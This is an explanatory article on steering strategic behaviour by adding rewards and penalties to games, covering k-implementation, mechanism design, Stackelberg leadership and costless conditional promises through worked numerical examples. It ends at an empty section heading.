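# Incentive design by changing payoffs: how outside rewards and penalties steer behaviour, and what they cost

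## The basic problem: a game, an outsider and added payments

Incentive design by changing payoffs means steering people, firms or computer programs by adding rewards or penalties to what they already stand to gain from their choices. Road tolls and subsidies for solar panels are examples. The party that adds the rewards or penalties is the designer, also called an interested party, a mediator, a planner, a principal or a leader in research papers. The designer changes only what each outcome is worth to the participants, without giving orders or changing the rules of the interaction. Economists study such interventions with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's gain depends on what the others do.

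### Two customers and two providers

Later papers build on the formulation of the problem in *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004), which begins with a small example. Two customers each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. A customer alone on the fast provider gains 6, and one alone on the slow provider gains 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves and so does each customer's gain. In each cell below, the first number is customer 1's gain and the second is customer 2's.

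| | Customer 2: fast | Customer 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Customer 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The customers are the players, and "fast" and "slow" are their strategies. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, which together determine the outcome. Each of the four cells is a profile. The numbers are payoffs, which measure what a player gains from an outcome, in money or on a scale comparable with money.

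Customer 1's best choice depends on what customer 2 does. If customer 2 chooses fast, customer 1 does better by 1 with slow (4 rather than 3). If customer 2 chooses slow, customer 1 does better by 4 with fast (6 rather than 2). Game theorists call the best choice given what the others choose a best reply. Neither customer has a dominant strategy, which is one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and strictly better than each alternative for at least some of the others' choices.

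The game does have Nash equilibria, profiles in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two of them are (fast, slow) and (slow, fast). The customers together gain 10 in either, but customer 1 prefers the first and customer 2 the second, and the payoffs don't determine which they will reach. If each goes for the equilibrium they prefer, both choose the fast provider and gain 3 each. If both give way, they gain 2 each. In a third equilibrium, each customer chooses at random and takes the fast provider four times in five. This treats them alike, but they choose the same provider 68% of the time and each gains only 3.6 on average. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a new administrator, who knows that the players will settle in some equilibrium but cannot predict what they will do when there are several.

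### What the outsider adds

Suppose an outsider wants the two customers to split up. In many settings it cannot order them to. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that a network manager cannot just change the communication protocols of a running system. A broker likewise cannot rewrite the rules of someone else's auction, but both can still promise money to the participants.

In a strategy profile *x*, player *i*'s original payoff is Uᵢ(x), and the designer pays player *i* an additional Vᵢ(x) if *x* occurs. The modified game, written U + V, has the same players and strategies, but player *i*'s payoff is Uᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(x). Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, call V a set of payment promises. V specifies a payment to every player for every strategy profile, though only one profile occurs.

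A simple V pays customer 1 a bonus of 2 for choosing fast, whatever customer 2 does. The top row of the table becomes (5, 3) and (8, 4). Fast is now better for customer 1 against either choice by customer 2. Customer 2 can work this out, and so takes the slow provider. This leaves one equilibrium, in which the designer pays 2.

Benevolent planners, firms and attackers all face this problem. A planner may want to change payoffs because self-interested choices can leave a whole group worse off. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) uses the example of the volunteer's dilemma, in which each player would rather somebody else stepped forward. A firm may want to change payoffs because it relies on people it cannot command, such as the content creators in *Compensation Design* by Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), who decide for themselves whether a platform's pay covers their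 costs. An attacker can tamper with payoffs to control behaviour indirectly, and Han and colleagues warn that this may be hard to detect if the altered payoffs stay within the usual range of values.

### Payments that change behaviour and payments that do not

Adding the same amount to a player's payoff under both options doesn't change that player's choice, however large the amount, because the player compares the two payoffs while holding the others' choices fixed. Suppose the designer gives customer 1 an extra 100 whenever customer 2 picks slow. Customer 1's payoffs in that column rise from 6 for fast and 2 for slow to 106 and 102. The gap is still 4, so fast is still the best reply. Customer 1 now has a much stronger reason to want customer 2 to pick slow, but doesn't control that choice.

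For the same reason, a per-unit subsidy can change a choice that a lump-sum rebate would not. A farmer might lose 10 by planting one hectare of trees and 30 by planting two. If every farmer gets a rebate of 100, planted or not, the payoffs from planting none, one and two hectares are 100, 90 and 70, so the farmer still plants nothing. With a subsidy of 15 per hectare, the payoffs are 0, 5 and 0, and the farmer plants one. At 25 per hectare they are 0, 15 and 20, and the farmer plants two. This assumes that the farmer's wealth doesn't affect the choice; a rebate that let an indebted farmer afford saplings could change what gets planted. Governments can likewise tax an activity and return the revenue in lump sums without undoing the tax's effect, as long as nobody's share depends on their own behaviour.

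*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) covers changes that act on each player's payoff in each cell separately. It shows that only two kinds, alone or combined, leave the equilibria unchanged in every possible game. One adds to a player's payoffs amounts that depend only on the other players' choices. The other multiplies all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, as a flat tax on every gain would.

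In a particular game, other small changes may also leave some equilibria in place. A bonus of 0.5 to customer 1 for choosing fast does not close the gap of 1 that favours slow when customer 2 chooses fast, so both unrandomised equilibria survive. The random equilibrium shifts, but oddly, the bonus to customer 1 changes only customer 2's behaviour. Customer 2 now chooses fast nine times in ten, while customer 1 still does so four times in five. This is because customer 2's odds in that equilibrium must leave customer 1 indifferent between the providers, and the bonus changes the odds needed to do that.

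Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, generalise this point into a method for splitting any game into components. They subtract from each payoff the player's average over their own options, with the others' choices fixed. For a customer whose rival is on fast, that average is 3.5; with the rival on slow, it is 4. These averages form the game's "nonstrategic" component, which doesn't affect the equilibria but greatly affects how well off the players are. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing this component alone can make the unrandomised equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal profiles, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses the same freedom for the opposite purpose, making a different profile better for the players by a set margin while holding fixed the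 equilibria and the payoffs at a chosen one. Two games can therefore produce identical behaviour even though the players are content with the outcome in one and would all like to escape it in the other.

A payment that changes one player's choice may also change how the others respond, and the recipient can end up worse off as a result. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving the supplier and the buyers of a harmful good.

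| | Buyers consume little | Buyers consume a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier produces little | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Supplier produces a lot | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

High production is dominant for the supplier, whose payoff is listed first. The buyers respond with high consumption, and each side gets 10. Now a government pays the supplier 2 for low production, which changes the payoffs in the top row, for low production, to 6, 14 and 11, 13. Low production becomes dominant, so the buyers cut their consumption. The buyers end with 14 and the supplier with 6, including the subsidy, even though the supplier chose low production freely and it gave the higher payoff whatever the buyers did.

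A dominant firm could use the same numbers for extortion. It would demand a fee of 3 from the supplier and threaten, if the supplier refused, to pay it 2 whenever it produced little. A supplier who thinks ahead pays the fee, because paying leaves it with 7 (10 less 3) and refusing leaves it with 6. But when Ramírez and colleagues simulated players who learn from repeated play, the supplier refused the fee and collected the 2, so the extorter lost money and would have done better to make no offer.

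### What a designer can and cannot do

The designer can base payments only on what it observes. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that it sees the players' actions but not the coin toss behind a random choice, unless the players are programs that a system administrator can read. It also does not see players' private information, and in some cases no budget can make up for that. In one of their examples, a player's right move depends on a private signal. After one signal, the designer would have to pay at least 7 more for "up" than for "down"; after the other, at least 1 more for "down" than for "up". A designer that cannot tell the signals apart has to offer the same payments after both, and no single set of payments can meet both requirements.

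The players must also believe the designer's promise to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe reliability as their designer's only source of power. If the designer lacks a reputation for reliability, Ramírez and colleagues suggest depositing the money with a notary or locking it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically once someone meets its conditions.

The designer in *K-Implementation* can only pay, a restriction economists call limited liability. Other designers can also fine. The network manager in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) uses both taxes and subsidies, and aims for payments that sum to zero in equilibrium. Being able to fine affects the designer's cost more than the players' behaviour. A fine of 2 on customer 1 for choosing slow gives the same incentive as a bonus of 2 for choosing fast.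 But if customer 1 chooses fast, the designer has to pay the bonus, whereas no money changes hands under the fine.

It also matters whether a payment to one player can depend on what the others do. A bonus tied only to the recipient's own choice must be paid every time they make that choice. If the designer can instead tie payments to particular combinations of the players' choices, some promised payments may never come due. Monderer and Tennenholtz use this to get the outcome they want in the two-provider game without paying anything.

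Budgets take several forms. The platform in *Compensation Design* has a fixed budget and does not know each creator's costs. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if it pays each creator according to the value they add to the rest, an equilibrium always exists. When each creator's cost is tiny relative to the budget, every such equilibrium achieves roughly half or more of the best value a fully informed platform could get for the same money. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, the designer intervenes over many rounds, and the total cost must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average cost per round shrinks towards zero. Han and colleagues also restrict which payoffs are allowed. For example, an administrator may only be able to give grades from A to F or pay wages in whole dollars.

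### Three different aims

"Getting the players to choose (fast, slow)" can mean three things, and they demand different amounts of the designer and of the players.

The least demanding aim is to make the desired profile an equilibrium. In the two-provider game it already is one, so the designer need not do anything, but the customers may still collide. A designer who wants more certainty can make the profile the only equilibrium by paying customer 1 any bonus above 1 for choosing the fast provider. Customer 2 still has no dominant strategy, however, and chooses the slow provider only because they are confident that customer 1 will respond to the bonus.

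The most demanding aim is to make each player's intended choice dominant, so that no one has to predict what the others will do. If bonuses may depend only on the recipient's own choice, the designer must offer customer 2 more than 4 for choosing slow, because customer 2 would do 4 better on fast if customer 1 also chose slow. With bonuses of 2 and 5, the designer pays 7 to secure an outcome that is worth 10 to the customers and was already an equilibrium without the bonuses.

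Monderer and Tennenholtz nevertheless require dominance, because it assumes so little about the players. Economists dispute whether people play equilibria, especially when a game has several, but under any reasonable account of rationality a player should avoid a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Han and colleagues require the strict version, in which the strategy the designer wants a player to use does better than every alternative, whatever the others do. A designer who can rewrite the payoffs outright needs only two payoff levels to achieve this, a high one for players who use the desired strategy and a low one for those who don't.

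A designer who pays with outside money and can attach a payment to any combination of players' choices ends up paying no more to make the desired actions dominant strategies than to make them an equilibrium. This result is due to Monderer and Tennenholtz, and *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) uses it as its point of comparison. It depends on being able to tie payments to choices, which employers seldom can do because they tend to see results rather than effort. For them, a more dependable outcome does cost more.

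*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) studies a worker whose pay on the wider job market depends on past successes and failures. A success may raise that pay more when the market expects hard work than when it expects shirking, so the employer can motivate the worker with a smaller bonus. An employer who relies on the market expecting hard work offers the small bonus, but one who must set a single fixed bonus and wants working to be the only equilibrium has to offer the large one. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) finds the same tension in teams. The cheapest contract under which everyone working is an equilibrium also leaves everyone shirking as an equilibrium, and ruling that out raises the employer's expected wage bill.

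## How this relates to mechanism design and to Stackelberg leadership

The designer in the two-provider game can only add payments to an existing game. The theory of changing payoffs overlaps with mechanism design, in which the designer writes the rules, and with the study of Stackelberg games, in which a leader influences others by committing first.

### Designers who write the rules

In mechanism design, the designer decides which messages the participants may send, who gets what after each combination of messages (the allocation), and who pays whom (the transfers). For example, an auctioneer decides what counts as a bid, which bid wins and what the winner pays. The designer doesn't know the participants' preferences, and they may have reasons to lie about them. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, describe a government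 that wants to split the cost of a public project in proportion to each participant's benefit. The government can't easily check the benefits that participants declare, and anyone who declares a smaller benefit pays less.

There are endless possible sets of rules, but the revelation principle narrows the search. In an equilibrium under any set of rules, people choose their messages according to their private preferences. The designer could instead ask people for their preferences and send those same messages on their behalf. Lying would only make the designer send a message that the person had already rejected under the original rules, so honesty is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome. Economists can therefore learn what any rules could achieve in equilibrium by studying only those under which people report their preferences truthfully.

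The best-known rules of this kind use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. Suppose an administrator assigns the two customers to different providers. Customer 1 gains 6 on the fast provider and 4 on the slow one, as before, but customer 2 now gains 9 on the fast one and 4 on the slow one. The administrator doesn't know these values, so it asks both customers how much more the fast provider is worth to them. The honest answers are 2 and 5, so customer 2 gets the fast provider. Without customer 2, customer 1 would have had it and gained 2 more, so customer 2 pays 2 and ends with a net gain of 7. Customer 1 pays nothing, because customer 2 would have had the fast provider anyway.

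Neither customer can gain by lying. If customer 1 answered 6, they would get the fast provider, pay customer 2's stated loss of 5 and end with 1 instead of 4. If customer 2 answered 1, they would get the slow provider and end with 4 instead of 7. The payment works because it makes each person's final payoff equal to everyone's total gain minus an amount that the person can't influence. For customer 2 that is 9 + 4 − 6 = 7. Each customer therefore wants the assignment with the largest total, and honest answers produce it. If the administrator gave the 2 it collects to customer 1, customer 1 would have a reason to exaggerate, because customer 2's charge equals customer 1's answer.

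Ho and colleagues apply the same idea inside a firm, where headquarters divides scarce resources between two divisions and only each division knows its own prospects. Headquarters pays division A a bonus equal to the profit division B should make from its share, judging by B's report. It then subtracts a sum that depends only on B's report. Division A now gains whenever the firm gains, so it has no reason to misreport. A can't change the subtracted sum, so the sum doesn't affect A's choice, and headquarters can set it so that there is always enough money for the bonuses.

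But honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose customer 1 answers 100 and customer 2 answers 0. Customer 1 gets the fast provider for free, and customer 2 could get it only by answering more than 100 and paying 100. Neither gains by changing only their own answer, yet the fast provider has gone to the wrong customer. The economist Eric Maskin set a stricter standard, under which every equilibrium must lead to an outcome the designer wants. In his setting, the participants know one another's preferences but the designer does not.

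Maskin showed that some goals fail this standard whatever the rules. Suppose the designer wants outcome *a*, and people's preferences then change, but nobody prefers anything to *a* that they didn't already prefer to it. Nobody has gained a reason to abandon the equilibrium that led to *a*, so it remains an equilibrium. If the designer now wants something else instead of *a*, the rules can't rule *a* out. With three or more participants, goals that still include the original outcome after any such change are achievable under one further mild condition.

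A designer who can only add payments can't ask for reports, assign customers to providers or close a provider down, and the customers can still collide if they ignore the money. But the designer needs no authority over the participants. It needs money, or at least credit, and a good idea of what each outcome is worth to them, since otherwise it can't tell how large a payment would change their minds.

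### Leaders who commit first

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the other idea related to incentive design, Stackelberg leadership, in 1934. In his model, two firms sell the same good, and one firm (the leader) can anticipate how the other (the follower) will respond. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) derives the profits for any straight-line demand curve. For example, the price might be 12 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, with no production costs.

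If firm 2 makes q₂ units, firm 1 earns (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The same formula holds for firm 2 with the roles reversed. When both firms choose at once, each firm's output is a best reply to the other's only if both make 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

If firm 1 now fixes its quantity first, it knows that firm 2 will reply with (12 − q₁)/2, so its profit is (6 − q₁/2)q₁. Its best choice is 6, firm 2 replies with 3, and the price falls to 3. Firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. This outcome requires firm 1 to be unable to change its quantity later, because once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5. If firm 2 expected that cut, it would produce more than 3.

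Firm 1 does far better by committing to a rule. Suppose it announces that it will produce 6 units if firm 2 makes no more than 0.1, and 12 otherwise. Producing 12 would drive the price to zero, so firm 2 would earn nothing if it made more than 0.1. Firm 2's best option is to make exactly 0.1 and earn 0.59. Firm 1 then earns 35.4, close to the 36 it could make as a monopolist.

| What firm 1 commits to | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
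|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A quantity | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A rule | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 35.4 | 0.59 |

Ho and colleagues call this a "reversed Stackelberg" problem because the leader announces its strategy first but acts last, after seeing what the follower has done. Control engineers often call it the incentive problem, hence the title of Luh, Olsder and Ho (1982), *A control-theoretic view on incentives*. A payment scheme has the same structure. The designer announces a rule, the players act, and the designer then pays what the rule specifies for their actions.

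Staňková (2009), in *On Stackelberg and Inverse Stackelberg Games*, gives income tax as an everyday example of an inverse Stackelberg game. The government publishes the tax schedule, and citizens then decide how hard to work and so how much tax they will owe. She also includes road tolls, but only if they vary with traffic. She treats the level of a fixed toll as the leader's move, which makes the game an ordinary Stackelberg one. The distinction depends on what counts as a move, since even a flat toll is a rule in the sense that only drivers who take the road pay it.

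*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves that a leader using such rules can induce any outcome that gives the follower at least what it could guarantee itself if the leader always responded in the most harmful way. The proof uses the same kind of rule as the market example. The leader plays its part in the desired outcome if the follower does too, and otherwise harms the follower as much as it can. In the market example, the follower can't guarantee itself anything, because the leader can always flood the market. With several followers, the leader can threaten to punish any follower that deviates alone. This makes the desired outcome an equilibrium among the followers, though perhaps not the only one.

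Ho and colleagues see a weakness in such threats because carrying them out may hurt the leader too. If firm 2 ignored the announcement and produced 3, firm 1 would have to give away 12 units when it could produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. Firm 2 may therefore doubt that firm 1 would carry out the threat.

Gentler rules sometimes work as well. In an example from Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, the leader chooses a number *x* and the follower a number *y*, and both want low costs. The leader's cost is (y − 5)² + x² and the follower's is x² + y² − xy. A leader who fixes *x* in advance can get its cost no lower than 20, with x = 2 and y = 1. If it commits instead to the rule x = 2y − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3y² − 30y + 100, which is lowest at y = 5, where *x* and the leader's cost are both 0. Choosing y = 4 would raise the follower's cost only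 from 25 to 28, and the leader's from 0 to 5. The follower still does much worse under this rule than under the fixed *x*, where its cost would be 3. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory usually lets the follower refuse to take part, whereas these games generally don't.

The electricity tariff that Ho and colleagues analyse uses money instead of threats. A utility wants its customers to use exactly as much power as it can supply. Suppose it can supply 8 units, and an extra unit is worth 10 − q to a customer who already uses q. A price of 2 per unit leads the customer to use 8. The utility can then add a fixed charge to raise its profit to the regulator's limit. The charge doesn't change how much power the customer uses unless it is above 32, in which case the customer would rather disconnect.

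An outsider who can only pay is in a weaker position than a leader who can threaten. Suppose the outsider wants firm 2 to produce nothing while firm 1 produces 6. Firm 2 could earn 9 by producing 3, so the outsider has to pay it at least 9 to produce nothing. Firm 1 got nearly the same result with its threat and left firm 2 with only 0.59.

### One optimisation inside another

Mathematicians write a leader's problem as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation. For a designer who changes payoffs, it looks like this:

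> Choose V to maximise W(x) − [V₁(x) + … + Vₙ(x)],
> where *x* is an equilibrium of the modified game U + V.

W(x) is what outcome *x* is worth to the designer, and the sum in brackets is what the designer pays the *n* players when *x* occurs. The first line is the upper level, and the second is the lower level, where the players settle into an equilibrium of the game the designer has given them. The designer controls V and can influence *x* only through it. To evaluate a single V, the designer has to work out how the players would respond, which is why these problems can be hard to solve (see "Computing the cheapest change").

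Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, apply this structure to a family of games at once. Their designer looks for a policy that takes any game in the family and returns changes to its payoffs, and they judge the policy by its average result.

When players choose from a continuous range and the designer can both tax and pay them, a simple scheme may be enough to steer them to a target. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, show that a charge or subsidy per unit plus a lump sum is enough if the designer knows the players' costs and those costs meet a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium. The rate per unit cancels each player's remaining incentive to move away from the target, and the lump sum sets the total payment there to whatever the designer wants.

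In the market above, suppose a designer wants each firm to produce 3, which maximises their joint profit. At that output, each firm's marginal profit is 12 − 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, so the designer taxes output at 3 per unit and gives each firm a lump sum of 9. The firms now act as if the price were 9 − Q, and the only equilibrium is 3 each. Each firm pays 9 in tax, gets 9 back and earns 18, up from 16, and the designer breaks even. Buyers lose because the price rises from 4 to 6, but they aren't players in this game, and a designer who cared about them would choose a different W.

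The two-level problem is incomplete when the modified game has several equilibria, because it doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Salas describes the two usual ways to complete it, which are to assume that the players will reach the equilibrium that is best for the designer (the optimistic approach) or the one that is worst (the pessimistic approach).

The two customers and their original payoffs illustrate the difference. Suppose (fast, slow) is worth 5 to the designer, any other outcome is worth nothing, and the designer can only pay customer 1 a bonus for choosing fast. An optimistic designer pays no bonus, since (fast, slow) is already an equilibrium, and expects a gain of 5. A pessimistic designer expects (slow, fast) unless the bonus rules it out, which takes a bonus of more than 1, as in the last section. A bonus of 1.01 is therefore better for the designer than 1.1,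 and 1.001 is better still. The gain can come as close to 4 as the designer likes but never reach it, so the pessimistic problem has no exact solution. Salas gives a small abstract example with the same defect. In practice, the designer can set the bonus at 1 plus the smallest coin available.

Even with a single follower, the two assumptions can lead to different results. In the market example, Averboukh's leader can earn the full 36 by demanding that firm 2 produce nothing. Firm 2 would then earn zero whatever it did, and Averboukh assumes that it would do what the leader wants. The rule above includes an allowance of 0.1 units to avoid relying on this assumption, so the leader earns less than 36.

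Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a choice to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. They select the one with the most evenly spread probabilities, which is always unique. With no bonus, the two customers then collide about 36% of the time, compared with never in the optimistic case and 68% in the random Nash equilibrium. They chose this equilibrium partly for convenience. Nash equilibria can suddenly appear or vanish as payoffs change, but if the players tolerate tiny losses, this selection shifts gradually enough for a computer to improve the payments step by step. That doesn't establish whether real players would behave this way.

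### When the promiser is one of the players

So far the designer has stood outside the game. In 2010, Anderson, Shoham and Altman studied internal implementation, in which the designer is one of the players and can make binding promises, before play begins, to pay the others depending on the outcome. This player has its own stake in the result, and each promised payment reduces its own payoff in the outcomes where it must pay.

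Suppose customer 1 promises to pay customer 2 an extra 5 if both choose the slow provider. This raises customer 2's payoff in that case from 2 to 7, so slow becomes better for customer 2 whatever customer 1 does. Customer 1 can then safely choose fast, get 6 and never have to pay. The next section discusses this effect. Customer 2 could make the same promise in reverse, but if both made it, their debts would cancel whenever both chose slow, and they would be back in the original game. As in Stackelberg's market, the advantage goes to whoever can commit while the other can't.

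Anderson, Shoham and Altman found that such promises often have counterintuitive effects on the players' payoffs, and that they can leave the group as a whole worse off, with no limit to the loss. They can do this by harming a third player. Suppose a hotel would gain 3 if a farmer drained a wetland, but the farmer would lose 2 and a village downstream would lose 100. If the hotel promises the farmer 2.5 to drain it, the hotel and the farmer each gain 0.5, and the village loses 100. An outside designer who cared about the total payoff would not make that offer, but the hotel has no reason to count the village's loss.

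### Changing beliefs instead of payoffs

A designer can also leave the payoffs alone and change what the players know, which economists call information design. In the two-provider game, a mediator could, without paying anything, toss a coin and tell the customers which of them should take the fast provider. If each expects the other to follow the advice, following it is the best reply. They then never choose the same provider, and each gains 5 on average, compared with 3.6 in the random equilibrium.

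Selective information can also push people towards a choice that suits the designer. Suppose a bridge has an accident on 30% of days, and drivers take a detour only if they think the chance of an accident is at least half. A city that wants more drivers to take the detour could issue a warning on every day with an accident and on three in seven of the other days. It would then issue warnings on 60% of days, and half of those days would have an accident. Drivers who know this policy would have just enough reason to take the detour whenever the city issues a warning. If the city reported accidents exactly, they would take the detour on only 30% of days, and if it reported nothing, they never would. The example follows Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion. Like a promise of payment, the policy works only if people believe that the city will stick to it.

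A payment can sway a player with a dominant strategy, such as the supplier of the harmful good in the last section, even though information about the other players' choices can't.

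## Promises that need not be paid

With bonuses for their own choices, making the two customers' intended choices dominant cost the designer 7. Monderer and Tennenholtz get the same result for nothing by attaching the money to the outcomes the designer wants to avoid. Their designer promises customer 1 a payment of 10 if both customers choose fast, and customer 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. The payoffs become:

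| | Customer 2: fast | Customer 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Customer 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Customer 1 now does better with fast whatever customer 2 does (13 rather than 4, or 6 rather than 2). Customer 2 does better with slow whatever customer 1 does (4 rather than 3, or 12 rather than 6). So customer 1 chooses fast, customer 2 chooses slow, and the designer owes nothing.

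The promises work like insurance. Customer 1's only reason to avoid the fast provider was the risk of meeting customer 2 there, and the promise more than covers the loss if that happens. Customer 2 has the same kind of cover for choosing the slow provider. Businesses and governments offer real guarantees that work the same way (see "Guarantees, refund bonuses and conditional bribes").

The designer doesn't need to promise as much as 10. With promises of 1 and 4, each customer's intended choice is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better, which is enough for dominance. The size of a promise doesn't affect what the designer pays as long as nobody can claim it, but it matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

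### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. The designer picks a set O of acceptable strategy profiles and promises non-negative payments. The promises implement O if every profile these players might reach lies in O. They are a k-implementation if the designer also pays no more than k in total in any of those profiles. The price of O is the smallest such k, or the limit if the designer can get arbitrarily close to a value but not reach it.

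For a single outcome *z*, the price has a simple formula:

> k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here z₋ᵢ stands for the strategies that everyone except player *i* uses in *z*. Each term in the sum is the most that player *i* could gain by deviating alone from *z*. The term is never negative, because player *i* can always keep the same strategy and gain zero. The formula holds for any finite game in which every player has at least two strategies.

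The proof first shows that no designer can pay less. Suppose some promises V leave zᵢ as player *i*'s only undominated strategy. In a finite game, as Chen and colleagues show, every dominated strategy has an undominated one that dominates it, so zᵢ must dominate all the others. In particular, it must do at least as well as any other strategy xᵢ when everyone else plays their part in *z*:

> Uᵢ(z) + Vᵢ(z) ≥ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) + Vᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

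The second step holds because payments can't be negative, so in *z* the designer must pay player *i* at least what *i* could gain by switching to any xᵢ. Adding up each player's largest gain gives the formula.

This amount is also enough. The designer promises each player exactly their largest gain from deviating if everyone plays *z*. If somebody else departs from *z*, the designer promises player *i* a very large sum for playing zᵢ. Player *i* is promised nothing for playing any other strategy. Playing zᵢ is then at least as good for player *i* as anything else if the others play their parts, and strictly better if they don't. Every player therefore has a dominant strategy, so they all play *z* and the designer never pays the large sums. If the others had only one strategy each, they could never depart from *z*, so the designer could not use the promise of a large sum to break a tie and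 would have to pay slightly more.

An outcome therefore costs nothing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by deviating alone. In the two-provider game, either way of splitting the customers is free. Putting both on the fast provider costs 2, because each could gain 1 by leaving, and putting both on the slow one costs 8, because each could gain 4.

The formula can fail in games with infinitely many strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who can either name any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receive that amount, or choose a strategy *z* that pays 0.5 or 10 depending on what the other player does. Every number is dominated by a larger one, so *z* is the only undominated strategy. Yet when *z* pays 0.5, the player would do better to name 0.9. The formula holds if the payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which rules out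 ranges like this one that have no largest member.

A designer who would accept any of several outcomes may pay less than one who insists on a particular outcome. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) gives a game in which each of four outcomes would cost 11 to implement alone, but a designer willing to accept any of the four pays only 2. Chen and colleagues characterise the sets of outcomes that cost nothing to implement as a generalised kind of Nash equilibrium. Roughly, for every strategy a player has outside the set, that player must have one inside it that does at least as well against anything the others might do within the set. Finding the cheapest promises for a set is computationally hard (see "Computing the cheapest change").

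### Where the designer has to pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs below, defecting is dominant, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player could gain 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so its price is 4. The designer can achieve it by paying each player a flat bonus of 2 for cooperating. If the other player cooperates, cooperating and defecting then both give 5, and if the other defects, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Tying payments to the other player's choice saved the designer the whole cost in the two-provider game, but it saves nothing here because a player gains most from defecting when the other cooperates, which is the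 outcome the designer wants.

An outcome that costs nothing to bring about can still be bad for the players. Eidenbenz and colleagues illustrate this with two bank robbers whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year for a minor crime. If one testifies against the other and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves four years. If both testify, each serves three. A robber can also confess, which gives the police enough evidence to jail both for four years. Testifying is dominant, so each expects to serve three years.

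The police commander now makes a further offer. A robber who confesses gets two years off if the accomplice testifies, and goes free with a reward worth another year if the accomplice stays silent. If both confess, neither gets a reduction or a reward. Confessing becomes dominant, so both robbers confess and each serves four years. The commander doesn't have to grant anything because both confessing was already an equilibrium: once one robber has confessed, nothing the other does can change the sentence.

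### Random choices

Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that an outside designer might prefer the equilibrium of the two-provider game in which customers choose at random, because it treats them alike. The designer sees which provider each customer chooses but not how they decided, so it does the randomising itself. It makes a separate draw for each customer, with an 80% chance of fast and a 20% chance of slow, and privately recommends the result. It also promises a large sum to anyone who follows the recommendation when the other customer doesn't, so it pays nothing if both follow.

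Following the recommendations is then a dominant strategy. If the other customer follows them too, no alternative is better on average, because the recommendations come from an equilibrium. If the other customer doesn't, the payment makes up for any loss. Monderer and Tennenholtz set the payment just above twice the largest payoff, but this is too little when a player disobeys only some recommendations.

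Matching pennies shows the problem. One player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. The rule sets the payment at 3. If the designer tells the first player to show heads, but the second always shows tails whatever the designer recommends, the first player loses 1 by following. The second player disobeys half the time, so the payment adds 1.5 on average, and following earns 0.5 in total. Showing tails instead would earn 1. A payment just above four times the largest payoff is enough in every game.

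The same device works for any correlated equilibrium, including the coin toss that sends one customer to each provider. In the last section, each customer followed the coin only if they expected the other to do so. If the designer also promises 5 to a customer who follows when the other doesn't, following is best whatever the other does. When both customers go to the fast provider, the one who was sent there gets 8, but would get 4 by switching. When both go to the slow provider, the one who was sent there gets 7, but would get 6 by switching. Both customers therefore follow the coin and still gain 5 each on average, and the designer again pays nothing.

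### When players know something the designer doesn't

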